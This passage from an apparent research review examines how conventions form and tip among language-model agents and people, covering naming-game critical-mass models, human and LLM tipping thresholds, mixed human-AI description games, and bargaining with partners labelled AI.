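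Chen also replaced the real records with invented ones. If the invented record showed everyone sharing equally, favouritism almost vanished. If it showed the agent's own group favouring the other side, the agent favoured the other side too. This held for all fifteen models. The best-known result in studies of people is that they favour their own group even when the groups are arbitrary, so a model repeating that result would have favoured its own group throughout. A defender of the leakage explanation could answer that conformity is also a well-known finding, and that the models could have been repeating that instead.

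This means that language models can treat bargaining partners differently by label and pass a learned pattern on to strangers, both of which the models of unequal conventions require. It also suggests how a small initial bias could grow. If the label makes agents slightly favour their own group, other agents will see this in their records and imitate it.

In one of Chen's variations, with GPT-4.1 mini, three agents formed one group and nine the other. The record of past rounds increased agents' favouritism towards their own group by 5.8 points among the minority and 4.3 among the majority. Differences in exposure may partly explain this gap. Each of the nine majority members gave points to one minority member per round, so if the program picked recipients at random, a minority member received an average of three such gifts per round, while a majority member received one gift from the minority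 every three rounds. This resembles the imbalance behind the cultural Red King effect, but Chen did not test whether the minority came to accept less.

Some newer models instead divided the points equally, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which did so in 590 of 592 replies. However, Astra responded strongly to an invented record in which each group favoured itself. Such agents might split points equally among themselves and still adopt an unequal custom where one already exists. The size of these effects also depends on the prompt. Rewriting it in plain prose removed the effect of past rounds for GPT-4.1 mini, but the effect persisted through every rewording for the nine stronger models.

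Chen's agents could hand out points without anyone's consent, so they never had to choose between a safe demand and a risky one, as negotiators do. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), language models negotiated over shared resources that they needed for different projects. They asked for equal amounts in 12.5% of rounds, and in nearly half of those rounds they could have reached a better result. The paper interprets equal division as a shortcut that spared the agents from finding out what each of them needed. Agents that split resources equally therefore don't necessarily care about fairness, and they might stop doing so once a different split becomes customary.

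A direct test of minority disadvantage would use the demand game. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) includes a version of this game in which two models divide 100 tokens. To test the Red King effect, researchers would need to add group labels, make one group smaller and let each agent keep its record from one partner to the next. Varying the size of the Low demand would then show whether the advantage shifts from one group to the other, as the theory predicts.

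## How a committed minority overturns a convention

In the 4/5/6 game, a small group often ends up with 4 because it adapts to the majority long before the majority adapts to it. But a small group that never adapts, like an agent with a fixed policy, can change what the majority does, since any adjustment has to come from the majority.

A committed minority is a subgroup that keeps to one option whatever its partners do. Suppose everyone in a naming game uses Q except a few players committed to M. When a Q user meets one of them, both lose points, but only the Q user may switch. When two ordinary players use different names, either may switch, so neither name gains on average. The committed players therefore keep converting others to M, and no committed players convert them back to Q.

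But these converts mostly meet Q users and tend to switch back. If the committed minority is small, converts return to Q as fast as new ones appear, and the convention survives. The critical mass is the smallest share of committed members that can overturn an established convention.

### A model with two names

Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2011), in *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities*, calculated the critical mass for a version of the naming game in which an agent can know one name or both. At each step, a speaker picks one of the names it knows at random and says it to a listener. If the listener already knows that name, both agents forget the other name. Otherwise, the listener learns it. An agent that knows only the old name can therefore give it up after hearing the new one twice in a row. According to *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017), the majority's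 name always wins this game if there are no committed agents.

Let p be the share of agents committed to the new name. Among the rest, let a be the share of the population that knows only the new name, b the share that knows only the old one, and m the share that knows both. In a very large population where anyone can meet anyone,

da/dt = m² + am − ab + (3/2)pm

db/dt = m² + bm − ab − pb

Without the last term in each line, the equations would treat the two names alike. The term ab, for example, covers meetings between agents who know different names. The listener learns a second name, and since either agent may be the listener, each name loses agents who know only that name at the same rate. Committed agents break this symmetry. They teach the new name to agents who know only the old one, at rate pb, and never learn the old name themselves. An agent who knows both names also drops the old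 one whenever a committed agent speaks to it, and half the time when a committed agent listens to it, hence the factor of 3/2.

In a steady state, both rates are zero. Writing b as z², any steady state in which the old name survives must satisfy

z³ − (2 − p/2)z + 1 + p/2 = 0

This has a usable solution only if p is at most 0.0979, so the critical mass is about 10%. With 5% of agents committed, the population settles with 89% still knowing only the old name. That share is 74% with 9% committed and 65% just below the critical mass, then falls to zero just above it. Most of the population can therefore still know only the old name when a few more committed agents would end the convention.

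The threshold is this sharp only in an infinite population. In a finite one, a minority below the threshold also wins eventually, through a run of lucky encounters. Xie and colleagues found that the wait grows exponentially with population size for such a minority, but only logarithmically for one above the threshold.

The figure of 10% also depends on the learning rule. *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus* (2015) finds that the critical mass falls to about 7% when only listeners change what they know. *The Emergence of Consensus* reports that the critical mass can lie between 10% and 40% if agents differ in how committed they are.

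### The experiment with people

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, tested for a critical mass among 194 people in ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, randomly paired players saw a picture of a face and each entered a name for it. Both gained 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't. Once a group had settled on a name, a committed minority kept entering a different one until the end. These committed players were computer bots, according to *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024), so the groups mixed people with very simple machines. Participants could not tell which partners were committed.

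In the five groups where the minority was below 25%, an average of only 6% of the other players were using the new name in the final round. In the five groups where it was between 25% and 31%, most of the other players switched, and at 31% all of them did. The largest minority that failed made up 21% of its group, and the smallest that succeeded made up 25%. In one pair of groups, the minority that succeeded had just one more player than the one that failed.

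The researchers had predicted a threshold of about 25% from a model that resembles Young's more than Xie's. *Supplementary Materials for Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018) describes the model, in which each player uses whichever name was most common among the last M names they heard. With M at about 12, this rule correctly predicted 80% of the participants' choices.

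A short calculation shows where the threshold comes from. Let q be the share of all names spoken that are the new one, and f(q) the chance that the new name makes up most of a sample of 12, counting a tie as half. In a steady state,

q = p + (1 − p) × f(q)

With 20% of players committed, this has a solution in which fewer than 2% of the others use the new name. With 24% committed, about 7% of them do. Above 24.2%, the only remaining solution is the one in which everyone uses it. Centola and colleagues found the same threshold in their simulations.

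If players knew exactly how common each name was, a committed group would need to be half of the population. A smaller group can win because players judge from small samples. When 30% of the names spoken are the new one, it makes up most of the last 12 names a player heard in about 8% of cases. Those players then use the new name themselves, so others hear it more often. Longer memories make such unrepresentative samples rarer, and the predicted threshold rises to 40% when players remember 100 encounters.

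The threshold also depends on what each name is worth. In the experiment, both were worth the same. If the old name were worth twice as much as the new one, the critical mass would be about 43% by the same calculation. In the simulations, it was below 10% when the new name was worth twice as much as the old. Centola and colleagues warn that 25% is "not expected to be a universal value". Ten groups are enough to show that a tipping point exists in this game, but people may be slower to give up conventions they care about than a name for a stranger's face.

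### Thresholds among language-model agents

Ashery and colleagues ran a similar test after their naming-game experiments. They filled every agent's memory with successful encounters on one letter, Q or M, and then added agents that always used the other. They counted the convention as overturned when 95% of recent encounters matched again. For most models, this had to happen within 30 rounds.

Populations of all four models usually settled on M when they started without memories, so M is the strong convention and Q the weak one. The table uses the raw counts that Ashery and colleagues report.

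| Model | Agents in the population | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

A Llama 3.1 population in which everyone uses Q moves to M on its own, but moving it back to Q takes 10 committed agents out of 24. Moving a Llama 2 population away from M takes a committed group that makes up two thirds of the population.

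Ashery and colleagues attribute the difference between strong and weak conventions to how often agents stray from them. Agents that have settled on a weak convention are more inclined to try the alternative, so a few committed partners can get them to switch. Agents on a strong convention soon accumulate records of past interactions that almost never lead them to deviate.

Claude's 21% is at the edge of the human range, but the comparison is rough. In populations of 24, each committed agent adds four percentage points. Centola and colleagues also used a looser standard of success, requiring only that more than half of the other players adopt the new name.

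The share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention also varied widely between models in larger simulations. When Passaro and colleagues let any two of 10,000 agents meet, the median share needed to overturn the word a population favoured ranged from 17% for GPT-4o to 44% for QwQ. For the less favoured word, it ranged from 0.2% for Llama 3.1 to 26% for Phi-4.

The share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention can also depend on which alternative they promote. In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) calculated this threshold for every pair of eight words for emotions. In large populations of a DeepSeek model, a committed group of 3% was enough to replace one word with another, while the reverse change took more than 63%. For a different pair, the two thresholds were 21% and 29%. The threshold also varied with the number of agents in small populations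 and stabilized only in larger ones. A threshold from a test with 24 agents may therefore be wrong for a market with thousands, even if all the agents run on the same model.

### Twelve models against the human range

In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) made the broadest comparison with people, running twelve models through several classic experiments. The naming game used 24 agents, ten names and a memory of five encounters. In separate runs, committed agents made up 10% to 40% of the population. Bin Tareaf defined the critical mass as the smallest share tested that overturned the convention in at least half of the runs.

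| Result | Models |
|---|---|
| Tipped at 20% | Qwen3-32B, Qwen2.5-14B |
| Tipped at 30% | Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B |
| Tipped at 40% | Qwen3-14B, Qwen2.5-7B, Phi-3 mini |
| Did not tip at any share tested | Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B |
| Formed no convention | Qwen1.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B |
| Not tested for tipping | R1-Distill 7B |

None of the seven measurable thresholds falls within the human range of 21% to 25%. For the two lowest, the difference may mean little, because a population of 24 cannot have exactly 20% committed members. Four agents are 17% and five are 21%. Each figure is also an upper bound, since the true threshold could lie between the share that worked and the next lower one tested. But the models that resisted a 40% minority clearly differ from the people in Centola's groups. Model size does not explain the pattern, since the Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters was harder to tip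 than both the larger Qwen3 model and the two smaller ones.

The high thresholds may partly reflect how these conventions formed. In five of the models, the first twenty encounters that Bin Tareaf could check were all matches, always on the first name in the list. When each agent saw the names in a different order, the populations took longer to agree but still settled on the same name. The committed agents were therefore probably trying to replace a name that the model favoured from the start, which Ashery and colleagues also found harder than replacing a less favoured one. People in Centola's groups had to find a name by trial and error and had less reason to prefer it to the alternative.

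In one run with Qwen3-32B, six committed agents converted the other 18 within 162 encounters, or between 13 and 14 per agent. Bin Tareaf presents this as an illustration because it is a single run of one model.

Details of the prompt can matter as much as the choice of model. Llama 3.1 8B, which formed no conventions in the standard setting, always formed one when its prompt described a self-interested character. Phi-3 mini stopped forming them when the prompt described the agent's character in a table instead of a sentence. All twelve models were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, and Bin Tareaf says the results do not show how leading models behave. Still, the results make it unsafe to assume that a group of agents has the same tipping point as a group of people.

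### Commitment without intent

The committed agents in these experiments follow a script, but an ordinary product can behave the same way. A firm may instruct its buying agents to quote prices without tax, or a model may keep a habit from training regardless of its record of past deals.

A committed minority can overturn a convention without hostile intent. Thousands of customers who leave the same default setting in place form a committed group, even if they don't know of each other. Passaro and colleagues note that their committed agents are ordinary agents with persistent opinions, and that nobody has to tamper with the other agents or their messages. Someone could also deploy such agents deliberately to change a convention, and the agents' partners would have trouble distinguishing this from a popular default.

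Whether committed agents can overturn a convention depends on how often people encounter them. If agents are 5% of the traders in a market but each makes ten times as many deals as a person, about a third of a person's partners are agents. If those agents share a fixed habit, their share of encounters could exceed the critical mass that Centola and colleagues found, even though few traders are agents.

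The critical mass a committed minority must exceed depends on whom it has to convert. A minority large enough to convert people might fail to convert agents running on Llama 2, but agents on a weak convention might switch easily even when the minority is too small to convert people. An operator who replaces one model with another may therefore make a convention easier or harder to overturn, even if the convention itself stays the same.

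### Holding out for a share

In bargaining, the critical mass also depends on the shares at stake. The table shows what fraction of one side must be committed to move the machinery market between an equal split and a convention that favours the buying agents. It assumes that the agents and human sellers know exactly how common each demand is on the other side, and that everyone who is not committed makes the best response.

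| Change | Who is committed | Share of that side needed |
|---|---|---|
| From 5/5 to 6/4 | Agents that always demand 6 | 20% |
| From 6/4 to 5/5 | Sellers who always demand 5 | 17% |
| From 5/5 to 9/1 | Agents that always demand 9 | 80% |
| From 9/1 to 5/5 | Sellers who always demand 5 | 44% |

At an equal split, for example, sellers start demanding 4 once more than a fifth of agents insist on 6, and the remaining agents then learn to demand 6 too. At 6/4, an agent that demands 6 loses the deal whenever it meets a seller who insists on 5, so it does better by demanding 5 from everyone if more than one seller in six insists on 5. Committed agents can thus impose a mildly unequal convention much more easily than a very unequal one, and a slightly smaller share of sellers can undo it. Traders who judge from a few past deals would respond less sharply, so the true thresholds could be higher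 or lower.

However, a seller who holds out for 5 while every agent demands 6 gets nothing instead of the 4 that other sellers receive. Those other sellers would gain from the change without losing any sales, so each has a reason to let someone else hold out. An agent with a fixed instruction to demand 5 would keep holding out, but the seller using it would still lose sales.

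## Conventions in mixed groups of people and AI agents

Unlike a bot that repeats one name, language-model agents adapt to their partners, though perhaps less than people do. People may also suspect that some of their partners are machines. Chen and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence so far on the conventions that mixed groups of people and language-model agents reach. Their agents followed instructions to keep or give up their own wording.

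Each group had 24 members and played 40 rounds. In every round, a program paired the members at random and showed them all the same tangram, a figure made of flat geometric pieces that can look like an animal or a person. Each member described it in one English sentence, then saw the partner's sentence and a score for how similar the two were in meaning. The higher the score, the more both partners earned. The people came from universities in China and knew that any partner might be an AI, but not how many agents there were. The agents ran on Qwen2.5-VL-32B, an open model that can interpret images.

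Agreement in the table is the average similarity between members' sentences in the final round, with identical sentences scoring 1. The last column gives the share of all possible pairs made up of two people or two agents.

| Agents | People | Agreement | Compared with people only | Pairs of the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (0%) | 24 | 0.695 | – | 100% |
| 3 (12.5%) | 21 | 0.751 | +8.0% | 77% |
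| 8 (33.3%) | 16 | 0.534 | −23.1% | 54% |
| 12 (50%) | 12 | 0.594 | −14.5% | 48% |
| 18 (75%) | 6 | 0.725 | +4.3% | 61% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that a few agents help people agree, a moderate number disrupts agreement, and a large majority restores it on the agents' terms.

The mix of people and agents may by itself explain part of this pattern. If people agreed only with people and agents only with agents, agreement would roughly follow the last column, falling in the middle and recovering at 75%. The agents also started with similar sentences, so a group with 18 of them would have scored fairly high even if nobody had changed anything. But this doesn't explain why agreement was lower with eight agents than with twelve, or why it was higher with three agents than with none.

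Judging by the number of participants, each mix was tested in only one group. Members of a group influence each other, so a group is closer to one observation than to 24 independent ones, and the very small p-values in the paper overstate the evidence. The 8% rise could easily be an ordinary difference between two groups. The fall with eight agents is more credible, because two other groups with eight agents of the same model, under different instructions, also agreed poorly.

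### Who moved towards whom

To find out which side adapted, Chen and colleagues measured how much closer each member's final sentence was to the other side's average position in the first round. With three agents in the group, the agents moved further towards the people (0.82 on average) than the people moved towards the agents (0.58), but the difference was not significant with so few agents. In the groups with eight or more agents, people moved significantly further than agents.

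The agents influenced wording before they influenced ideas. Chen and colleagues took the words that were still in use in each of the last five rounds and looked at who had used them in the first three rounds after they appeared. When agents made up a third of the group, they report an agent contribution of 60.7%, adjusted for group size. On this measure, 50% would mean that agents and people had used the words equally often per head, so 60.7% means that an agent used them about one and a half times as often as a person. Without the adjustment, agents account for roughly 44% of the early uses, which is more than their share of the group but less than half.

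The researchers scored ideas in a similar way, after clustering the sentences by meaning. With eight agents, the agents' score was only about 36%, so people still had more influence per head over what the group thought the figure looked like. With 18 agents, their score was 100%.

The groups also settled on different kinds of description. People and agents in the group with three agents described the figure as a sitting rabbit, while those in the group with 18 listed shapes, using words such as "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical". On a scale from 0 to 1 for how far a description compares the figure to something in the real world, the average was 0.80 in the group with three agents and 0.05 in the group with 18. All the groups described the same figure, and the difference might have been smaller for a figure with a more obvious likeness.

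### Why people moved towards the agents

Chen and colleagues give two reasons. The agents were copies of one model, so their first sentences were much more alike than people's. The agents also changed less than people did over the session.

The researchers measured adoption, which is how much closer a member's sentence moves to the partner's from one round to the next, and persistence, which is how similar a member's own successive sentences are. In the first 20 rounds, people adopted significantly more than agents did. In the last 20, both adopted less and persisted more, as expected when a convention is forming. But people's persistence rose by 0.143 and agents' by only 0.059, so the agents' behaviour had been closer to its final state from the start.

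Adoption can be low even if agents are not stubborn, because an agent has little to adopt from another agent that uses nearly the same sentence. In the group with 18 agents, about three quarters of an agent's partners were other agents. The experiments with different instructions are a better test of stubbornness, because they kept the model and the number of agents the same.

| Eight agents in a group of 24 | Agreement | Influence on ideas relative to wording |
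|---|---|---|
| Told to keep their own wording | 9.6% lower | 117.8% higher |
| Told to adopt their partners' wording | No significant change | 42.8% lower |
| Smaller model, usual instructions | 0.725 instead of 0.534 | 22.9% lower |

The last column compares ratios of the agents' score for ideas to their score for wording. This ratio would also rise if agents lost influence over wording, so 117.8% is not simply the increase in their influence over ideas. Still, the two instructions had opposite effects, as one would expect if agents gain influence by changing less.

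The smaller model, with 7 billion parameters instead of 32 billion, could not keep its descriptions consistent from one round to the next, which shows that an agent can change a great deal without adapting to anyone. People had no stable descriptions from the model to move towards, so they mostly agreed among themselves.

### Partners people took for AI

After the last round, each person reviewed nine of their encounters, guessed whether the partner had been a person or an AI, and rated on a five-point scale how willing they would be to adopt the partner's sentence. Ratings were 0.46 points lower when people thought the partner was an AI, after adjusting for the similarity of the sentences and a few other factors. People were more willing to adopt sentences that resembled their own or were close to the group's average.

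These are guesses about partners, so cause and effect may be reversed. People may have guessed that a partner was an AI because they would not want to adopt the partner's sentence, such as a list of triangles. The analysis also treats 495 ratings from 55 people as if they were independent, which makes the estimate look more precise than it is.

In the group with 18 agents, the reluctance reversed. But people in that group agreed less with its final description than people in the group with three agents did. Chen and colleagues interpret this as conformity, where people accepted the agents' wording because it had become the norm and not because they liked it. That is plausible, but the group included only six people.

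*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), a review of research on language and perception, reports that people adopt a partner's vocabulary more strongly when they believe the partner is a computer. This is compatible with the reluctance described above if people use a machine's words mainly to make sure it understands them. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, saw signs of this when 40 people solved picture puzzles with GPT-4.1. Only the model could see the pieces' internal code numbers, such as "ID16", but people often used them too once it had mentioned them.

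People's beliefs about their partners matter less when nobody can tell who did what. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) grouped three people with a bot labeled either human or AI. All four could contribute to a shared fund, and afterwards saw only the group's total. The label changed people's contributions by less than 5 tokens out of 100. In bargaining, people see their partner's demand, so the encounters in the description game are the closer comparison.

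### Pairs that fail to agree

Conventions form poorly in pairs of one person and one AI. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) had pairs communicate about ten tangrams. One partner described a figure and the other tried to pick it out, and they swapped roles after every turn. Each figure came up five times over 50 turns. The AI was GPT-5, which received the same instructions as people.

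| Pair | Correct choices at first | Correct choices at the end | Words per description at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 6 |
| Two AIs | 56% | 99% | 56 |
| A person and an AI | 54% | About 70% | About 30 |

Pairs of people soon shortened their descriptions to labels such as "the ice skater". Pairs of AIs kept their long descriptions but reused them so consistently that they stopped making mistakes. Mixed pairs improved but remained far behind both other kinds of pair. Because they improved, the paper's statement that they failed to form conventions is slightly too strong. Often, the person proposed a label and the AI did not adopt it.

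Jones and colleagues then told the AI to use short, vivid comparisons and to shorten them over time. Its messages became as short as people's, and 59% of its partners believed it was human. Pairs of a person and the AI became slightly more accurate, but they stayed well below human pairs both in accuracy and in how much they reused words from one description of a figure to the next. Two AIs with the same instructions did very well together. Jones and colleagues infer that partners need to see the figures in similar ways, and that copying a style does not make them do so.

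*LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an even worse result from an experiment in which one partner described pictures of baskets to the other, with the same roles for all four rounds. When GPT-5.2 described the baskets to a person, accuracy started at 85% and fell by about 15 percentage points per round. The model sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order and kept adding new words to descriptions that had already worked. When the person gave the descriptions, the AI kept bringing back terms from earlier rounds. People rated their AI partners below 3 out of 5 for capability, helpfulness and adaptability, and rated human partners above 4.

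In that experiment, pairs of AIs also became less accurate, which seems to contradict the other study. *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Paige and colleagues, 2026) compared the two styles of instruction on the same basket task. Pairs of AIs were highly accurate with both, but they shortened their descriptions substantially only when explicitly told to. A general request to be concise but informative had little effect. The comparison did not include people, so it does not explain the difficulties of mixed pairs.

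### How pairs and groups differ

A person in a mixed pair has only the AI to build a convention with. If the AI doesn't adopt the person's label, such as "the ice skater", there is no one else who can. In a group with 21 people and three agents, the same label can spread among the people first, and the agents then encounter it from nearly every partner. With 18 agents and six people, the agents' descriptions have the same advantage. Agreement was weakest in the groups between these extremes, where neither side had a large majority, as in a mixed pair.

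The tasks differ too. Chen and colleagues paid members directly for writing similar sentences about one figure. In the pair experiments, partners succeeded only if one understood the other, and they had to distinguish ten or twelve similar objects. A person can copy "an asymmetrical arrangement of triangles" without knowing which figure in a grid it describes. High agreement in Chen and colleagues' task therefore does not guarantee success in the pair task.

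A mixed group might also have two conventions, one among people and one among agents. An average over all pairs would partly hide this, so separate figures for pairs of people, pairs of agents and mixed pairs are needed to show whether it happened. This matters in bargaining because a market may have one custom for deals between people and another for deals with agents.

### Testing the slow-side prediction

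The models predict that the smaller side adapts more unless it learns much more slowly. In a group of 24 with three agents, each agent met people seven times as often as each person met agents, and with eight agents, twice as often. The agents moved further in the first group and the people in the second, so the responsiveness ratio appears to have fallen below 1 between 12.5% and 33.3% agents. This would mean that the agents learned more than a seventh as fast as people but less than half as fast. The estimate is rough because it relies on one group at each share, with only three agents in the first, and assumes that how far members moved reflects how fast they learned.

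The direction of the change and the greater influence of persistent agents over ideas both fit the prediction. But besides adapting slowly, the agents had the advantage of starting with similar descriptions. If 16 people begin with 16 different sentences and eight agents begin with nearly the same one, the agents' sentence is the most common in the group, and people have a reason to move towards it however quickly the agents adapt. This initial similarity could account for much of the agents' influence in the groups with the usual instructions. Testing this would require agents that change as little as those in this experiment but start with varied descriptions, for example because they run on different models.

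AI agents can adapt to people more than people adapt to them. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, studied real conversations between people and ChatGPT in eight languages, using transcripts from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 era. The study measured how much more likely one side was to use a kind of word just after the other side had used it. In English, the increase for common nouns was 44 percentage points for the model and 14 for the user. For function words, such as pronouns and articles, it was 7 points for the model and 3.5 for the user. People adapted to the model about as much as they adapt to each other. Some of the model's adaptation probably comes from its role, because an answer has to use many of the nouns in the question, but this explains the function words less well.

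But a chat model usually keeps little of this adaptation when it talks to its next user, while people use its words in other conversations. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* describes an analysis of about 740,000 hours of podcasts, in which words ChatGPT overuses, such as "delve" and "meticulous", abruptly became more common after ChatGPT's release.

### Shared wording and divided payoffs

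In these experiments on wording, as in the naming game, both partners receive the same reward and neither has a safe option like a demand of 4. People may like the result less, as the six people in the group with 18 agents apparently did, but they do not receive a smaller share. The experiments can show which side adapts, but not whether adapting lowers its payoff.

When each player bears an individual cost, the side that does not change its behavior can do badly. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), groups of 20 chose between two roads for 40 rounds. A trip took 20 minutes plus 80 minutes multiplied by the share of the group on that road, so an even split gave everyone an hour. Each round, a message named the road that had been less crowded in the previous round and warned that others might switch to it. Nearly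 all the agents, which ran on GPT-5.4 mini, kept avoiding that road, while people learned to take it.

| Agents in a group of 20 | Agents' average trip | People's average trip |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61 minutes | 61 minutes |
| 10 | 67 minutes | 57 minutes |
| 15 | 80 minutes | 44 minutes |

This evidence comes from eight groups of each kind, so it is stronger than a comparison of single groups. People in the groups with 15 agents adapted and gained from it, choosing the emptier road 62% of the time in the first few rounds and 95% of the time in the last ten.

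Being slow to adapt helps a side only if the habit it keeps benefits it once the other side has adjusted. Holding to a demand of 6 does so if partners are willing to concede, but staying on a crowded road does not. With 15 agents on one road and five people on the other, an agent could have cut its trip from 80 minutes to 44 if it alone had switched roads. So the split was not a convention in the sense used here, even though it lasted. It depended on agents that kept making a choice that was bad for them, and a retrained model or a different message could end it.

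## How people and AI agents divide gains

When people and AI agents have to agree on how to divide gains instead of on a wording, the convention they reach should depend heavily on what people initially demand from partners they take to be AI, and on what AI agents initially demand or accept.

### The cost of an AI label

In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, an experiment on the first point, 2,234 people bargained in groups of three. No AI agents took part, but each player saw the other two labelled "Human" or "AI". In each of ten rounds, a group had 12 points to divide. Any two players could settle the round by holding the same division for ten seconds, and a player outside the deal got nothing. Each point was worth 25.5 pence at the start of a round, and its value fell steadily to zero over two minutes. Groups and labels stayed the same throughout, and players did not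 know their own label.

In groups with both labels, players labelled AI earned £0.725 per round, about 18% less than the £0.879 earned by players labelled human. Players did not know their own labels, so the gap must have begun with how others treated them.

| | Labelled human | Labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Included in the final deal | 88.2% | 83.5% |
| Average payoff when included | £0.996 | £0.873 |

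Worse terms account for about 71% of the gap and exclusion for 29%. This differs from an earlier experiment with the same bargaining rules, in which women earned less than men mainly because other players left them out of deals. The percentages describe the gap but don't isolate two causes, because the bargaining also determines who joins a deal.

Players labelled AI were already at a disadvantage in the opening offers. When players labelled human faced one opponent of each kind, they first offered 3.3 points to the human and 2.4 to the AI. Players labelled AI offered 3.2 to the human and 2.6 to the AI. In deals that all three players accepted, players labelled human earned about £0.117 more than those labelled AI. The last player to join such a deal got 2.6 points less than the first, but players labelled AI were not reliably more likely to join last. Among players who joined at the same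 stage, those labelled AI got about half a point less than those labelled human.

The evidence that AI agents get worse terms is weaker in two-player deals. People kept only about a tenth of a point more with an AI partner than with a human one, a difference that could be due to chance.

### A norm people already had

The gap depended on which label was in the majority.

| Group | Players labelled human | Players labelled AI | Gap |
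|---|---|---|---|
| Two human, one AI | £0.882 | £0.659 | £0.223 |
| One human, two AI | £0.873 | £0.756 | £0.117 |

The single human in the second kind of group earned more than the two AI players, so the label itself mattered and being outnumbered was not the main cause.

Opening offers would produce part of the larger gap in groups with one AI player even if being in the minority had no separate effect. A single AI player faces two people who each have a human alternative. The average opening offers it receives from both opponents add up to 4.8 points, compared with 6.4 for each human player. In groups with two AI players, the totals are 5.1 for each of them and 6.5 for the human. The difference in offers is therefore about a fifth larger when humans are in the majority, but the difference in earnings is almost twice as large, so later bargaining must have added to it. Exclusion contributed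 to this, as a single AI player missed out in 19% of rounds and the human players in its group in 11%.

Most of the gap must have been there from the beginning, rather than developing as people learned to take more from AI players. The estimated gap shrank by 0.4 pence per round. Even at the upper end of the 95% confidence interval, it would have grown by less than 4 pence over the whole session, compared with an average gap of 15 pence. The most likely explanation is a norm that people brought with them, like the inherited norms in O'Connor's simulations.

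Players also showed some signs of learning. In groups with two AI players, those players at first favoured the human as a partner. By the fitted trend, the human was the partner in 58% of their two-player deals in the first round but only 47% in the last. The payoff gap in these groups was also smaller in the second half of the session, while in groups with a human majority it was slightly larger. This pattern would be expected if the outnumbered player does worse over time, whatever their label. But the researchers did not formally test this comparison between the two types of group, and the explanation fits less well with the finding that players labelled human increasingly favoured human opponents in their opening offers.

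Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, provide more direct evidence of a prior norm. They asked 2,658 people in the United Kingdom and the United States how socially appropriate various decisions about dividing money would be, and paid a bonus for matching the most common answer. Either a person or a language model acting on a person's behalf made the decision. Participants did not bargain with anyone, so they could not have learned these standards from the game.

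When the other side could not refuse, participants rated a model's divisions as less appropriate than a person's, although the most common answers stayed the same. When the other side could refuse, participants considered it more appropriate to reject an offer from a model than one from a person, but no less appropriate for a model to reject a person's offer than for a person to do so. An agent that demands 6 may therefore meet more resistance than a person would, while an agent that refuses to take less than 5 may not.

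### When a person receives the gains

The labelling experiment gives little evidence that people treat an AI agent better if they know that someone will receive its share. The researchers told some groups that the AI players were autonomous agents, and others that these players might be people who had delegated their decisions to an AI. The gap was £0.160 with the first description and £0.148 with the second, though the confidence interval is wide enough to include a gap about half as large.

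Experiments with real payments to a beneficiary found a larger effect. In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) had people bargain live over 100 points with another person or a GPT-based agent. The two sides took turns making up to three offers, and each rejection reduced the value of any later agreement. If both sides cared only about their own points, the first proposer would offer 16 and the other side would accept.

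People made higher offers to other people than to the AI. Telling them that the AI's earnings might go to another participant did not significantly raise their offers, but it made them more willing to accept unfair offers from the AI and led to earlier agreements. Fu and colleagues suggest that the first proposer's strong position left little room for generosity, whereas someone deciding whether to reject an offer had to think directly about who would lose.

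In *Ultimatum Bargaining*, Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues found that people playing a one-shot version of this kind of game generally treated human and algorithmic opponents alike, but were more willing to give up money when the algorithm's earnings went to a person. People may respond more to a beneficiary who really gets paid than to a line in the instructions about delegation, which could explain why the labelling experiment found so little difference. The three games also differ in other ways, and only the labelling experiment let people choose between partners.

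Knowing that a person would receive an agent's gains affected what people accepted more than what they offered, so its effect on a convention may depend on which side opens. Suppose the agents in the machinery market open by demanding 6, and sellers are more willing to accept the remaining 4 because a person receives the agents' gains. Fewer of the agents' demands then fail, so the agents have less reason to lower them. If the sellers open instead, knowing about the beneficiary may not help the agents much.

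### How language models bargain

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* found that language models had an accommodating style in a three-player trading game. Each player started with ten chips of every colour. The players' private values for most colours differed, so they could gain by trading. On each turn, one player proposed a swap and the other two decided whether to accept it.

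The 216 human participants tended to offer about as many chips as they asked for. The language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, often offered more than they asked for, sometimes five chips for one, and proposed more trades that would have cost them money. The Bayesian agents, which estimated the other players' values from their past decisions, asked for more than they offered, and other players often rejected their proposals.

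In the version with three colours, GPT-4o groups achieved 62% of the greatest possible gain and human groups 59%, despite their different styles. Groups of Bayesian agents did best, with 74% to 80% across the three versions of the game. Each group contained only one kind of player, so the totals measure how well a group found worthwhile trades, not who would get the larger share if a language model bargained with a person. The researchers suggest that people who recognise an accommodating model may start to demand more from it.

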